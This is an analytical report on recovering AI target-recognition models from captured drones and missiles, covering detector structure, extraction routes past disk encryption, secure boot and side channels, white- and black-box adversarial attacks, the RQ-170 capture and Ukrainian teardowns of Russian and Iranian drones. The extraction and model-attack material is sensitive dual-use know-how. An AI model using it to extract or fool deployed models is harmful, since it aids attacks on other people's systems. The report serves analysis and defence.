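# Recovering AI models from captured drones and missiles

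## What a recovered drone holds and how its AI model could be taken

Armed forces collect enemy drones and missiles that crash, land or are brought down by air defences. Their engineers take them apart, in what is called a teardown, to identify the components and, where possible, read the software. Engineers did the same with captured aircraft and radars long before drones, but many of today's weapons carry a small commercial computer that runs an image-recognition model, software that identifies objects such as trucks or fuel tanks in the camera picture. A wreck may therefore contain a file that determines which objects the weapon reacts to.

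An army that obtained this file could study it for errors and look for ways to deceive the weapon. It is hard to tell from public evidence whether anyone has done this or how much it would help. Most of that evidence comes from the Ukrainian side of the war in Ukraine, above all from Defence Intelligence of Ukraine (DIU), the military intelligence service, which publishes teardowns on the War&Sanctions portal.

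### The parts of an AI-guided drone

A camera supplies the pictures. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports that DIU's parts list for the V2U, a Russian attack drone, includes a Sony image sensor. The Shahed-136, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone, can carry an infrared camera instead. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (2025) describes one in a Shahed that Ukrainian forces shot down in Sumy region in June 2025.

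The pictures go to an edge module, a small computer that runs an AI model inside the weapon without a network link. Both of these drones had a Jetson Orin, which the American company Nvidia sells for AI and video processing. DIU found a Raspberry Pi 5 (a cheap single-board computer) and a Chinese mini PC in the Molniya-2R, a Russian reconnaissance drone, according to Militarnyi's *Molniya on Windows 11*. The module stores its operating system, programs and any model on either a chip on the board or a separate drive.

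A flight controller, usually a separate and much simpler circuit, keeps the aircraft level and moves the control surfaces. It needs no AI, and on a remotely piloted drone it carries out the pilot's commands. On an AI-guided drone, the edge module sends it corrections, such as "target is drifting left". The module often does this only during terminal guidance, the last part of the flight, after an operator has chosen a target on a screen. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts the average range of target recognition in combat at about 1 kilometre, up from 300 metres, and the range in the best conditions at up to 2 kilometres.

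The last part is the radio, which sends video to the operator and receives commands. The V2U had a modem and a SIM card for the mobile network. A drone without a control radio is more likely to be autonomous, although a missing antenna can only rule out steering by radio.

### What a detector is made of

The model of most interest is the detector, a neural network that finds and labels objects in a camera image. For each object, it outputs the corners of a box, a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. An examiner needs four things to reproduce its behaviour.

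The architecture is the arrangement of the network's layers, and builders can use a public one. *Ultralytics YOLO26*, a 2026 paper by Jocher, Qiu and colleagues at the company that publishes YOLO26, calls the YOLO family the most widely deployed real-time detectors in industry. In these networks a "backbone" turns the image into maps of visual features, a "neck" combines the maps at several scales, and a "head" converts the result into boxes and labels. The company offers the code for download, so little about the architecture of a weapon built on it is secret.

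The weights are the numbers the network learned in training, and they determine its output for a given input. Builders usually start from public weights and continue the training on their own labelled pictures. The labelling is the laborious part. In *Optimizing YOLO27, YOLO26, YOLO11, and YOLOv8 for Fine-Grained Small-Object Detection and Segmentation*, Sapkota and Karkee (2026) trained detectors to find parts of unripe apples. Four people spent about two months marking 8,259 objects in 600 photographs for the training. Someone who copies the weights gets the benefit of such work without doing it.

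The class list names the categories that the detector can label. The public YOLO26 weights come with 80 everyday categories, so a list of military vehicles in a recovered drone would show that someone had trained the model to detect them. Even without the names, an analyst can work out the number of categories from the model's output. In one of the two output formats that Ultralytics, the publisher, documents, each candidate position has four numbers for the box and one for each category, so subtracting four gives the number of categories.

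The confidence threshold is the score below which the program discards a detection. The demonstration on the Ultralytics site uses 0.25. A higher threshold yields fewer false alarms but more missed targets. The threshold is a setting in the surrounding program, so an examiner who has only the weights may not know the score at which the drone would have attacked.

Storage can hold other material of military value. When jamming cuts off satellite navigation, a drone can find its position by comparing the ground below with stored images. DIU thought it "likely" that the V2U does this, since it found only one satellite-navigation module. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* quotes a developer who describes a drone that corrects its position when it recognises features such as crossroads. Stored terrain images would show an examiner which area the drone was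 to cross. Storage may also hold passwords and cryptographic keys. *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning* (2026), a study of attacks on drone swarms, lists forensic extraction from downed drones as a realistic way for an attacker to get them. An attacker with such a key could pose as a member of the swarm without owning a drone, which may be more useful in the short run than having the detector.

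### How large the file is

The smallest detector in the YOLO26 family has 2.4 million weights. Developers commonly store each weight in four bytes, which makes 9.6 million bytes. The chip maker Qualcomm's *YOLO26-Detection* page lists the file at 9.2 MB, which matches if a megabyte is 1,048,576 bytes. Edge modules can also work with weights rounded to one byte each, which would take 2.4 million bytes. Qualcomm's rounded version takes 3.2 MB, about the size of a phone photograph. The extra space presumably holds the description of the layers and the scaling values that rounding requires.

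The largest detector in the family has 55.7 million weights, or about 223 million bytes at four bytes each. At an assumed reading speed of 20 megabytes a second, which is slow for modern storage, the small rounded file takes less than a fifth of a second to copy and the largest detector's file takes about eleven seconds. An examiner who does not know where the model is can copy a full 64-gigabyte drive in a little under an hour.

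YOLO26 is a civilian product and is used here only as a measure of size, but there is reason to expect models of about this size in a cheap drone. *Does YOLO26 Truly Offer Advantages Over Its Predecessors for Edge Deployment?*, a 2026 benchmark on fish farming, ran twelve detectors on a Raspberry Pi 5, and all those of the smallest size processed more than six images a second. Larger networks run more slowly on the same board, and a drone closing on a moving vehicle has little time to spare.

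Copying the model is thus the easy step, and the obstacles come before it. In an attack drone, the warhead's explosion, the impact or a fire may destroy the storage. The builder may also have encrypted it.

### Three routes to the model

The most direct way to take the model is to copy the weapon's unencrypted storage and search the copy, which requires only that the memory still works. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) reports a close parallel on phones, where a model was recovered from a component of Google's Android system by analyzing the component's stored files alone, without running it. The builder may have converted the model into a form tuned to one type of chip, which makes the model harder to modify but doesn't remove the information it contains.

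An attacker could also take the model by defeating the protection of the storage or the start-up process. The Jetson modules have two relevant features, and a builder has to switch on both.

Encryption at rest means storing files in scrambled form, so that a copied memory chip is unreadable without the key. NVIDIA's *Disk Encryption* explains that on Jetson Orin modules, one key encrypts the data and a passphrase locks that key. At each start, the module derives the passphrase from a stored secret and a number unique to the device, inside a protected area of the processor. Someone who removes the storage can read only a small partition of start-up files, which stays unencrypted. Nobody has to type a password, which suits a drone, but a captured module that still starts normally will also unlock its own storage. NVIDIA therefore lists two threats that the feature does not cover, a security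 hole in a running program and stolen login details.

Secure boot prevents a chip from starting software that isn't signed with an approved key. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* describes a chain of checks that begins with code built into the processor. That code verifies the next program against keys stored in fuses, tiny elements on the chip that the builder can write only once. Further checks cover the stages that load the operating system. An examiner therefore can't start a captured module with their own software, which would otherwise be a convenient way to reach the files. Secure boot does not encrypt the storage, however, so if the builder enabled it but left encryption off, the first route is still available.

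The two features cover different gaps, so an examiner may be able to recover the model if the builder used only one, left a default key in place or protected the login badly. A model must also be readable in working memory while it runs, and *Breaking SafetyCore* concludes that encryption alone does not stop someone with full control of the running device from copying it from there. Military designers can add anti-tamper measures, which delay, prevent or detect the extraction of technology from captured equipment.

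The remaining route is a side-channel attack, which infers secret values from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions while it runs. This could in principle get around both protections, because the chip has to compute with the real weights whatever the state of the files. The attack needs a working module, and laboratory results remain partial. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no attack that has extracted every layer of a realistic trained model from an edge device.

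### Four levels of recovery

Announcements about captured drones tend to run together achievements that differ greatly in difficulty. It helps to sort them into levels.

1. Parts identified. The examiners know which chips and boards the weapon contains. A photograph with legible markings is enough evidence.
2. Software, settings or stored data read. The examiners have opened files and can show, say, a class list, a confidence threshold or terrain images.
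3. Model file copied. They hold the weights and can run the detector on pictures of their own choosing. Convincing evidence would be a demonstration of this, or confirmation by an outside laboratory.
4. Knowledge used against the weapon. Someone has changed a decoy, a paint scheme or a tactic because of what the examiners learned, and ideally has measured the effect.

The fourth level does not presuppose the third. A class list alone tells a commander which vehicles to hide first.

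Most confusion arises at the bottom of the scale. A photograph of a Jetson shows that the weapon could run a model, but not which model it ran or whether it ran one at all. The same board could follow a patch of the image that an operator has marked, which requires no class list, or match terrain for navigation. *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, the Institute for Science and International Security's summary of the parts in a Russian attack drone, says the Jetson module "enables" the drone to seek and track objects autonomously. That is a fair description of what the hardware permits, but readers can easily take it for a finding about software. DIU's account of the Shahed is similarly loose. It says the module "allows" a comparison of camera images with "downloaded models", which could mean neural networks or stored reference pictures.

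Inference from behaviour is better evidence, but it is evidence of autonomy, which is compatible with every level of recovery, including none. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* argues that the V2U is autonomous, citing its lack of parts for operator control, its onboard computing power and its behaviour in battle. The lack of control parts seems to conflict with DIU's statement that an operator can fly the V2U over the mobile network through its modem, though the two accounts may concern different versions of the drone. The clearest public claim to reach the second level concerns the Molniya drones of 2026. The Insider, citing a New York Times investigation, reported that Ukrainian examiners found in these drones unencrypted terrain images and code containing the target categories.

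The lack of public reports about the upper levels is weak evidence that nobody has reached them, because a service that has copied an enemy's detector has good reason to keep that secret. If the enemy found out, it could train a new one.

### What the attacker knows

The value of a copied model file depends on how much an attacker could do without it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on AI models by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can calculate which small change to an image will most disturb the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. NIST's general definition of white-box also includes knowledge of the training data, which a weapon would not need to carry. Under that definition, a recovered model file supports only a "gray-box"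 attack, but the architecture and weights are enough to calculate the image changes.

A captured module is still of some use even with its protection intact. If it starts, and the examiners can feed it pictures and observe its reactions, they have black-box access without reading any of its files. An army with no captured module can design deceptions on a surrogate model, a stand-in for the enemy's, before using them against the real one. These deceptions often transfer because, according to NIST's summary of the research, different models learn partly overlapping boundaries between categories.

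Builders normally install the same model on every unit of a type, so the loss of one can expose the model on all of them. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) describes this risk in phone apps, where an attacker who extracts the model from one device has white-box access to the copies on all the others. A drone's model stays exposed until the builder replaces it. That may not be long because, according to CSIS, the recognition models in Ukrainian drones need continuous updates with new battlefield data to stay accurate as the enemy adapts.

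## Iran's capture of an RQ-170 in 2011

The most famous capture of a drone predates the AI-guided weapons described above. In late November 2011 the CIA lost control of an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth flying-wing reconnaissance drone made by Lockheed Martin, and a few days later Iran had it. No published account, Iranian or American, describes anyone recovering an AI model from the aircraft, which went down more than three years before the first YOLO detector came out. The case is still useful evidence about erasure and encryption, and it shows how hard it is for outsiders to check a government's claim to have read data from a captured drone.

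Operators lost contact with the drone on 29 November, according to Fox News. Iran announced the capture on 4 December and said it had happened at Kashmar, about 140 miles (225 km) inside the country. State television then showed an almost complete aircraft with a dent in the left wing and anti-American banners covering the undercarriage. The United States at first acknowledged only that a drone had gone missing over western Afghanistan. Unnamed officials soon confirmed to reporters that it was an RQ-170, and President Obama said he had asked for it back. Iran refused and, according to The Day's *The drone shot down by Israel was an Iranian copy*, said Washington should apologise for invading its airspace.

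### Malfunction or electronic takeover

Good Morning America reported that Pentagon spokesman John Kirby saw no sign of "hostile activity of any kind". Another official estimated in 2011 that there was a "95 percent chance" of a malfunction, according to NDTV's *The Beast Of Kandahar*, but this was a guess based on general experience with drones. The CIA then reviewed the loss for ten weeks. According to Fox News, the investigators thought one of the drone's three main data streams had begun sending bad information to the operator, who may have landed the aircraft by mistake. A congressional official familiar with the review said the loss was "not the result of Iranian interference or jamming". But the investigators could not reproduce the fault and did not have the aircraft.

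The rival account comes from an Iranian engineer quoted anonymously in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* in December 2011, who said he worked on the captured drone's systems. He said Iranian specialists first jammed the drone's communications link, which forced it onto autopilot. They then sent it false GPS signals ("spoofing"), so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its home base in Afghanistan. He said the two sites are at almost the same altitude, but the difference of a few metres damaged the drone's underside, which was why the banners were there.

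Parts of this are plausible. GPS signals are weak, and researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory described in 2003 how an attacker could gradually lead a receiver to a false position. A former US Navy electronic warfare specialist told the newspaper that such a diversion was "certainly possible", though not easy. American engineers objected that the RQ-170 navigates mainly with an inertial system, which calculates position from the aircraft's own measured movements and needs no outside signal.

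The dates also fit the engineer's story badly. Iran Times inferred from the gap between the loss and the announcement that up to five days may have passed before anyone stumbled on the drone. Specialists who had chosen the landing place would have known where to look, although Iran may have had reasons to delay the announcement.

A senior military source told Fox News in December 2011 that the drone was programmed to fly level and find a place to land if it lost contact with its operators, so the intact airframe doesn't favour either account. The symptoms in the CIA review don't help much either, since a receiver fed false signals could also produce data that "was not lining up", as the congressional official put it. The malfunction account seems more likely because it needs fewer things to have gone right for Iran, but the public evidence isn't conclusive.

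The engineer said that the method worked without anyone having to crack the control signals, so even if his whole story were true, it would not show whether Iran could read encrypted storage.

### Destroying the wreck

American officials considered three ways of keeping the drone out of Iranian hands, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fox News summarised. Commandos sent from Afghanistan or allied agents inside Iran could retrieve it, a team could go in and blow it up, or aircraft could bomb it. The officials rejected all three because Iran might have discovered the mission and accused the United States of an act of war.

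Dick Cheney, the former vice president, thought this was a mistake. ABC News' *Cheney Blasts Obama for Failure to Act on Downed U.S. Drone* (2011) quoted him as saying that the right response was "to go in immediately after it had gone down and destroy it". He conceded that recovering the drone would have been difficult but said that Obama could certainly have ordered an air strike.

An air strike would have required knowing where the drone was, and it isn't clear that Washington did. Government Executive's *Drone was gathering intelligence when it went down in Iran* (2011) reported that officials had used a projected glide path and assumed the drone was just inside the border. Iran said it was 140 miles further in. The officials may have known more than they told reporters, but if they didn't, Cheney's option was much less feasible than he made it sound.

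Bombing the RQ-170 would have ruined the airframe and probably the sensors, but a memory chip is a much smaller target and might have survived in the debris. Destroying lost aircraft is also practical only for rare and expensive ones, since no army could do it for every cheap attack drone that fails to explode. In April 2026, when American forces were already in Iran to rescue the crew of an F-15E fighter, the United States said that it had itself destroyed two transport planes and four helicopters there.

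### What was still on board

The drone's designers had programmed it to dump its data after a malfunction, according to Fox News, but the review raised the possibility that the faulty data stream had prevented this. Iran's Fars news agency had already said in December 2011 that the drone was meant to destroy its sensitive data automatically but "failed to do so", Good Morning America reported.

Software that erases data on a malfunction must first detect one, and it may not recognize wrong but well-formed data as a malfunction. Erasure can also be incomplete. Deleting a file on an ordinary computer usually removes only the entry that points to it, and the contents stay until something overwrites them. In April 2012 General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, head of the aerospace division of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, said that his people had "recovered part of the data that had been erased", according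 to PRI's *Iran says it 'cracked' codes of downed American stealth drone*. His statement implies that the erasure ran at least in part, which contradicts the Fars version.

Encryption at rest protects stored data without needing a trigger. A former intelligence official told Fox News that the drone's data was thought to be encrypted and hard to access. He didn't say where the drone kept its keys, and encryption gives much weaker protection if the key survives in the wreck than if the aircraft loses it when the power goes off.

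A third safeguard is to store little information on the aircraft. PRI cites a CNN report that defence officials doubted Iran could extract much, because the RQ-170 had technology to minimise the intelligence on board. A reconnaissance drone can send its pictures home and keep few of them, but an attack drone that has to recognise targets without a radio link must keep its detector on board until the attack.

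### Iran's claims and how far they can be tested

The first Iranian claim about the drone's software came on 12 December 2011, days after the capture, when Parviz Sorouri, who headed the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said that Iran was in the "final stages" of unlocking it, according to Space War's *We will reverse-engineer US drone* (2011).

On 22 April 2012 Hajizadeh offered four "cues" meant to show the Americans how far his experts had got. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran's cyber prowess* gives the details, and the table compares them with what was public by then.

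| Hajizadeh's cue | Already public | New |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the drone in California on 16 October 2010 | Lockheed Martin, the maker, has its Skunk Works plant at Palmdale, California | The date |
| A flight from Kandahar on 18 November 2010 | The type flew from there, and its nickname was "the Beast of Kandahar" | The date |
| A return to Los Angeles in December 2010 with technical problems | The maker's location | The month and the problems |
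| A flight over Osama bin Laden's hideout two weeks before the raid of May 2011 | US sources had linked this kind of stealth drone to the watch on the compound | The timing, and that it was this aircraft |

Anyone who followed the press could therefore have supplied the places, but the dates might have come from the aircraft, presumably from a maintenance or flight log. Tyler Rogoway, who ran a website on military aviation, took the specificity as a sign that the general was "talking about real things", and the security consultant Jeffrey Carr saw some likelihood that Iran had succeeded. But the dates are evidence only if they are right, and the people who could check them were in the US government. Leon Panetta, the defence secretary, said he would "seriously question" Iran's ability to do what it claimed. He declined to discuss particulars and did not dispute any of the dates.

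If all four cues were accurate, they would put Iran at the second level of recovery, reading stored data. They would not show whether Iran had recovered the sensor recordings or the flight software, both of which may well have had more protection than a record that ground crews consult between flights. An informant could also have supplied the same dates.

In December 2012 Hajizadeh said that "all data" had been "completely decoded" without help from China or Russia (Associated Press, in The Washington Times, 2012). He had already told state television in April that "all of this has been decoded by us", so either the April statement was exaggerated or the December one added little.

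His one new finding was that the drone had not flown "a single nuclear mission over Iran". Shane and Sanger (2011), in *Drone Crash in Iran Reveals Secret U.S. Surveillance Effort*, had reported that the drone was part of an American effort to watch suspected nuclear sites. Both statements could be true if other aircraft of the type had flown those missions. Iran published no flight log that would allow a comparison.

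The best evidence that Iran recovered data from the drone is a video it released in February 2013, which it said came from the drone's own camera. The Aviationist (2026) accepts it as footage from the aircraft's time at Kandahar Airfield. If so, some recordings survived the erase function and Iranian engineers could read them. But Iran may instead have intercepted the video while the drone was transmitting it. In 2009, Iranian-backed militants in Iraq used cheap commercial software to download live, unencrypted video from American Predator drones. Whether the RQ-170's link could be intercepted the same way is not public.

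Little information about the capture has become public since. The journalist Emma North-Best (2018) filed a freedom-of-information request for the US Air Force's records on the incident, including damage assessments, but the request's public page lists no released files. In September 2026, Trevithick (2026) wrote in *New Details About Secretive RQ-170 Sentinel Drone Squadron Shared With New Award* that it was still "very rare" to hear anything about the squadrons that fly the RQ-170.

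The Air Force still flies the RQ-170, which is some evidence against the worst fears of 2012, when one analysis speculated that a drone full of data and operating software could expose the whole American fleet. The Aviationist notes that documents leaked in 2023 recorded nine RQ-170 missions over the Black Sea since September 2022. The Air Force could have replaced keys and software since the capture, so the drone's continued use is better evidence of how lasting the damage was than of what Iran read.

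Iran has continued to claim captures of US drones. When it took a US submersible drone in September 2026, the Pentagon confirmed the loss but again blamed a malfunction, which it said had occurred more than a day earlier (i24NEWS, *Iran seizes US submersible drone, Pentagon confirms*, 2026). The following month, Iran claimed to have recovered an American target drone intact (Trevithick, *Let's Talk About The U.S. Target Drone Iran Claims To Have Recovered*, 2026).

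### The flying-wing copies

Iran's most visible use of the RQ-170 was to build aircraft that look like it. Brookings' *What Does the Downed U.S. Drone in Iran Mean for U.S. Security?*, published soon after the loss, argued that the basic shape was the least valuable part because everyone knew the essentials of a stealthy aircraft. The coatings, the internal electronics and above all the sensors were worth more, it argued, and the sensors perhaps included an advanced radar that a stealth aircraft can use without giving itself away. It said Iran probably couldn't reproduce these technologies itself and would probably trade access to them with China or Russia.

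In May 2014 Iran displayed a copy, the Shahed 171 Simorgh, next to the original. People familiar with the RQ-170 called it a static mock-up, but Iran later showed similar drones in flight. In 2016 the Revolutionary Guard released pictures of the Shahed 191 Saeqeh, which it said could carry four guided bombs. An infographic that The Aviationist reproduces lists the Shahed 171 as a full-size copy, the 191 as 60 per cent of the original's size and a further model, the Shahed 161, as 40 per cent. Some versions have a piston engine and a propeller instead of a jet. Shrinking a shape is fairly easy, but the original's internal parts wouldn't fit a drone less than half the size, so the smaller models are evidence of little more than a copied outline.

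On 10 February 2018 an Israeli Apache helicopter shot down an Iranian drone that had entered Israel from Syria, and Israel recovered the debris. Brigadier General Tomer Bar, the Israeli Air Force's chief of staff, called the drone a copy of the RQ-170 and identified it as a Shahed 171, according to Defense News (2018). Tal Inbar, an Israeli drone specialist, wasn't sure, because the Shahed 171 was supposed to have a jet engine and he could see no trail of hot air in the released video. A military spokesman said he couldn't confirm it was a Saeqeh either, because the debris was still being examined.

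The Day reported that the Israeli military gave the drone's wingspan as about 85 feet. A full-size copy of the RQ-170 should measure about 66 feet, and a Saeqeh, at 60 per cent scale, about 40 feet. The figure is therefore probably a mistake and doesn't show which of the two the drone was.

Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu held up a piece of the wreck at the Munich Security Conference eight days after the shootdown. In February the director general of Israel's Intelligence Ministry described the flight as "not an attack, but a test". In April the military announced that the drone had carried explosives and was on its way to attack, a conclusion based partly on an analysis of its trajectory, according to Israel Hayom (2018). Israel was a party to the fight and had its own reasons to publicise the drone. It seems to have published nothing about the electronics or software, which would show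 whether Iran had copied more than the wing.

On 2 April 2026, US Central Command released a video of a strike on an Iranian flying-wing drone on the ground. According to The Aviationist, the targets in the video may have been decoys. UNN's *US destroyed Iranian Shahed-171, created after capture of secret RQ-170 drone* says experts have doubted for years that Iran matched the RQ-170's sensors, electronics or stealth.

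### The ScanEagle and the Shahed

Iran had more success copying a simpler drone, the ScanEagle, a small American surveillance aircraft whose design goes back to a civilian one for spotting fish. In December 2012 the Revolutionary Guard showed on television what it said was a captured ScanEagle. Hajizadeh said that Iran had already copied one it obtained earlier, but The Washington Times noted that he offered no evidence. In September 2013 Iran unveiled the Yasir, a close relative of the ScanEagle with some design changes. It went into production, and Syria also came to use it. Hajizadeh's claim therefore had substance, at least for the airframe, which is a reason not to dismiss every Iranian claim. But the Yasir doesn't show that anyone read the ScanEagle's software.

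The United States has since copied an Iranian drone. An American official told TWZ that the US military had "got hold of" a Shahed-136 and reverse-engineered it, and that the resulting attack drone, LUCAS, "pretty much follows the Shahed design". According to FlightGlobal, one large difference is that LUCAS drones can coordinate autonomously as a swarm. SpektreWorks, the Arizona company that developed LUCAS, could copy the airframe from a captured Shahed, but it added the swarm software itself.

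## Parts found in Lancet, V2U, Shahed and S-71M weapons

Ukraine has a steady supply of Russian wrecks to examine, whereas Iran had one RQ-170. The Ukrainian government publishes some of what engineers find in them on the War&Sanctions portal. *AI-enabled Russian loitering munition built on NVIDIA, Sony & Intel components* (Vincent, 2025) reports that the country's anti-corruption agency and foreign ministry set up the portal in 2022 to expose those who support Russia's war, knowingly or not. DIU maintains the part that covers weapons. In March 2026, this part listed 5,534 foreign components from 190 weapons, with the maker and country of each component and links to firms involved in buying them (DroneXL, 2026).

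The portal exists to support sanctions, and officials tracing a supplier need to know who made and sold a board but have little use for the files on it. War & Sanctions' *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025), for example, names a computer module, its maker and the maker's home country. It includes a request for information about the module's origin, date of manufacture, use and supply route, but contains nothing about software. DIU may know far more than it publishes. The portal mostly documents the first level of recovery, the identification of parts, and public claims about what the weapons can do are usually inferences from those parts.

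### The Lancet

The Lancet-3 is a small attack drone made by ZALA Aero, a subsidiary of the Kalashnikov group. An operator on the ground controls it, and its range is about 40 km according to the maker. In March 2023 the activist Pavlo Kashchuk posted photographs of the inside of a Lancet that had malfunctioned and fallen to the ground. Sundries' *Russian kamikaze drone "Lancet" equipped with NVIDIA Jetson TX2 computer* lists the parts visible in them, including a Jetson TX2, an older Nvidia module, as well as a Xilinx Zynq chip and a chip from the South Korean company SK Hynix. The Zynq combines ordinary processor cores with circuits that can be configured for a particular task, such as preparing video. Many of the other parts had no labels.

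The Institute for Science and International Security also listed a Czech electric motor and a satellite receiver from the Swiss company u-blox with built-in protection against jamming. In some pictures, tape covered the motor's logo.

These findings are solid, since anyone can check them against the photographs. The claim that the Lancet looks for targets by itself has weaker support. In its key findings, the institute states that the Jetson "enables" this and that the drone can do it "alone or in groups". Later in the report, it says more cautiously that the Lancet is "purported" to have AI capabilities and that designers can program such modules to spot possible targets and pass them to an operator. It cites a Forbes article for autonomous attacks in groups, so that part of the claim did not come from the teardown.

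In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2 June 2025), the Institute for the Study of War comes close to the opposite judgement. It counts the Lancet among drones with machine vision, which it defines as the ability to memorise the image of a target and stay locked onto it even when the target moves. It says such drones "cannot independently distinguish targets" and still rely on people to do so.

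Video of attacks is the strongest evidence for this view. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Lancets reportedly had trouble with their lock-on mode in late 2023 and early 2024. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Other footage showed Lancets striking artillery and rocket launchers but never attacking camouflaged targets. Publicly released combat footage is usually selected to favour the weapon, so a failure that appears in it is stronger evidence.

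The swerve doesn't show what the TX2 was running, because two different failures would look the same on video. A program that follows a marked patch of the image can jump to a similar-looking patch when the picture changes quickly, and a detector can give the debris a higher score than the vehicle.

The paper containing the Institute for the Study of War's judgement also describes an exception, an unnamed Russian swarm drone, then being tested in groups of two to six, that reportedly detected, classified and selected targets without an operator's approval. Later evidence has weakened the general judgement further. In 2026, as The Insider reported, Ukrainian officials and experts concluded that a Russian drone had picked its own target in the last stretch of its flight, after operators had sent it to a particular petrol station. Examiners also found target categories in software from Russian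 drones (the Molniya case). This evidence supports the claim that a drone can choose a target in a place that a person has picked, but not that it can roam the battlefield looking for targets.

None of this evidence comes from a Lancet. The latest claim about that drone is in UA.News' *Russia has equipped the Geran-4 and Geran-5 with electronic warfare-resistant navigation systems*, which reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on defence technology known as "Flash", said the Russian military had long used image-based navigation on the Lancet, the V2U and the Molniya. If he is right, the Lancet's TX2 has been used for navigation, which requires no detector. The Institute for Science and International Security's strong claim therefore remains unproven, and the lock-on failures make it rather doubtful for the Lancets of 2023.

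### The V2U

The V2U is a smaller and slower attack drone. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* lists a wingspan of 1.2 metres, a payload of up to 3.5 kg and a cruising speed of 60 km/h for up to an hour. Russia seems to have used it since February 2025 and more heavily from that May, according to Vincent. DIU published its teardown of the drone in June.

Hubina (2025) reports in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* that, according to DIU, the Jetson Orin is part of a Chinese minicomputer, the Leetop A203. DIU also found a solid-state drive, a rangefinder, and a modem with Russian labelling but Chinese components. The modem's SIM card came from a Ukrainian mobile operator. The portal lists the Sony sensor as a 12.3-megapixel IMX477 and also lists an Intel card for Wi-Fi and Bluetooth.

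DIU identifies the V2U's Leetop board as an A203, while Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* identifies it as an A603. DIU had physical access to the drone, so A203 is probably correct, unless different V2Us carry different boards. The difference matters to someone buying an exact copy but hardly affects what the drone can do, because the Jetson does the computing and the Leetop board mainly provides power and connectors.

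DIU inferred that the V2U navigates by terrain images. Because the drone has only one satellite-navigation module, DIU concluded that Russia was probably moving away from satellite navigation in response to Ukrainian jamming, and then assumed that terrain matching had replaced it. The single module is weak evidence on its own. A cheap drone may carry one receiver because one is enough, and a designer who had given up on satellite navigation could have left it out. Even if Russia is moving away from satellite navigation, the replacement may not be terrain matching, since an operator who sees the video over the mobile network can navigate by eye. The solid-state drive would suit terrain photographs, but it would also suit a detector or recorded video.

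Beskrestnov later agreed with DIU about the V2U, but he also works for the Ukrainian state, and the report of his remarks includes no recovered images. The inference is probably right, since Russia has used the method on other weapons. Terrain images read from a V2U's drive would be direct proof, but DIU's published account lists the drive among the Chinese-made parts without describing its contents.

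DIU called the V2U's ability to search for and select targets autonomously its "key feature", but the portal's entry says only "automatic targeting possible". DIU may have had evidence beyond the parts. A week earlier, the Institute for the Study of War had described an unnamed swarm drone that also had a Jetson, a rangefinder and a fast drive of more than 100 gigabytes. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 of them a day. That description fits the V2U fairly well. If it is the same drone, Ukrainian observers had seen many of them fly, which is better evidence of autonomy than a computer board.

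A part's purpose can be hard to tell from the part alone, as with the Wi-Fi card. Vincent presents the card as part of the drone's ability to communicate. It could link the drones in a swarm, but a crew could equally use it to load a mission before launch.

The SIM card may have been the most immediately useful find. It shows that the drone used Ukraine's own telephone network. A mobile operator that knows the card's number could block it and look up which masts it had connected to, without anyone having to open the computer.

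### The Shahed MS series

The Shahed-136 that Ukrainian forces shot down in Sumy region in June 2025 belonged to the new MS series. Ukrinform's *New deadly Shaheds now fitted with camera, AI* gives the fullest version of DIU's findings. Besides the infrared camera and the Jetson Orin, the drone had a radio modem and an improved Iranian Nasir navigation unit. DIU inferred from the body material and the layout of the electronics that Iran had built the drone, and from certain changes that Russia may have helped to modernise it. The portal lists the computer as a Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit, a complete board that Nvidia sells for learning and prototyping.

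The Nasir unit protects satellite navigation, which is separate from the camera and the Jetson. A receiver with several antenna elements can compare the signals at each one and suppress those coming from a jammer's direction. In principle, an array can suppress one fewer jammer than it has elements. The new Nasir had eight channels, but the examined drone's antenna had only four elements, so it could deal with about three jammers from different directions. DIU confirmed that the system works with eight-element antennas. The designers kept improving satellite navigation while they added a camera, which suggests that the camera supplemented satellite navigation and did not yet replace it.

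According to DIU, the Jetson compares images for "additional guidance or automatic target selection". Additional guidance can mean only correcting the course, so the Jetson may not select targets. DIU also did not specify one purpose for the radio link, which it said could transmit video, telemetry or commands for a group of drones. It said the drone could also be used for reconnaissance and that DIU's study was still under way.

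Other accounts were less careful. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone* (Khrystoforov, 2025) presents the ability to "recognise and strike predefined targets" as an established new capability. Major General Vladyslav Klochkov went much further in a LinkedIn post that Tom's Hardware reported, calling the drone a "digital predator" that identifies targets, selects the most valuable one and works in coordinated groups. He listed much the same parts as DIU, plus configurable chips like the one in the Lancet. A list of parts can't show that software ranks targets by value, and the Tom's Hardware article cites no other evidence for it.

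www1.ru's *NVIDIA Module Found in Geran-2* (2025) appeared three days before DIU's announcement and offers a Russian view. (Geran-2 is the Russian name for the Shahed-136.) It claims that the drone can recognise targets in flight and strike up to 150 km deep, but adds that an operator can also fly it by its video picture. That both sides describe target recognition might seem to settle the matter. But the article is about a module "found" in the drone, so it may well have relied on Ukrainian photographs, and each side has reasons to make the drone sound formidable. The more modest reading is that an operator uses the infrared picture to choose a target and the Jetson helps to hold it. This accounts for every part DIU found, including the radio link, but so does automatic selection with the radio as a backup.

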